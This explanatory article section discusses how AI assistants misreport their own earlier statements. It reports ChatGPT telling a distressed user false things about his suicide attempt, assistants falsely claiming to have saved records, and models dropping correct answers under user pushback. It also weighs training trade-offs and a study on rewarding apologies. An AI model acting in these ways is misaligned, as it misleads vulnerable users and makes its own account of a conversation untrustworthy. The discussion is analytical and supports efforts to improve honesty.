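In its system card, Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 scored particularly high on following the constitution in an automated audit. The card also describes the model's unjustified confidence, so a model can score high overall on following the rules and still have a specific problem with honesty.

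### People at greater risk

Under the October 2025 Model Spec, assistants should acknowledge a distressed person's feelings without confirming beliefs that have no basis. When Michael Lines asked ChatGPT to help him understand his suicide attempt, this guidance would have ruled out describing it as a spiritual unveiling. But an honest account of those weeks also had to include what ChatGPT had told him and the fact that it was false.

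Switching models partway through a conversation may complicate an assistant's account of it. In October 2025, OpenAI said it was moving sensitive parts of conversations, such as those showing acute distress, to models that handled them better. The new model may well give safer advice, but it might then be held responsible for a promise that another model made.

A relative or support worker can help by reading the original messages with the user, rather than asking the assistant to explain or summarise them. Together they can separate what the assistant wrote from what the user remembers, and confirm what the user remembered correctly. For someone with a memory impairment, keeping a dated copy of important answers outside the chat is safer than relying on the assistant's promise to remember them. Any claim by the assistant that it saved a record or sent a message to the company needs to be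 checked separately.

Section 76 and the EU's requirement that chatbots disclose they are AI do little to help when an assistant gives a false account of a conversation.

### When conceding more makes answers worse

An assistant that admits mistakes more readily may also give up more correct answers. Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how often users object to answers that are actually wrong. Let *w* be the share of disputed answers that are wrong. Suppose training raises the share of wrong answers the model corrects by *a*, and the share of right answers it abandons by *b*. The training improves accuracy only if

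w × a > (1 − w) × b

Suppose users dispute 100 answers, of which 10 are wrong. Training raises the rate of correcting wrong answers from 20% to 60%, which fixes four more, but also raises the rate of abandoning right answers from 2% to 8%, which loses about five more. Users end up with slightly fewer correct answers even though the model has become much better at admitting mistakes. If 30 of the 100 answers were wrong, the same training would fix 12 more and lose about four. Both calculations assume that every abandoned wrong answer becomes a right one, which was far from true of ChatGPT in the 2023 medical test.

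Developers can avoid much of this conflict by training the assistant to admit what it said separately from training it to admit that its current answer is wrong. An assistant can say "Yes, I told you 31 March" and still maintain that the deadline is 14 March. The training software can check the admission against the transcript and reward the model for accepting true accusations and rejecting false ones. When a user objects, the assistant should look back at the conversation, but it should change its answer about the deadline only in response to evidence.

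Another experiment by Li and colleagues suggests why rewarding apologies would be a mistake. They used hard questions that GPT-4.1 consistently got wrong, often with the same answer each time, apparently because it believed its mistakes. Most of the wider gain in honesty disappeared when they trained the model to call those answers false, but much of it returned when they trained the model to report what it believed, even though the belief was wrong. A model trained to apologise for errors it can't recognise may therefore learn to apologise without becoming more honest.
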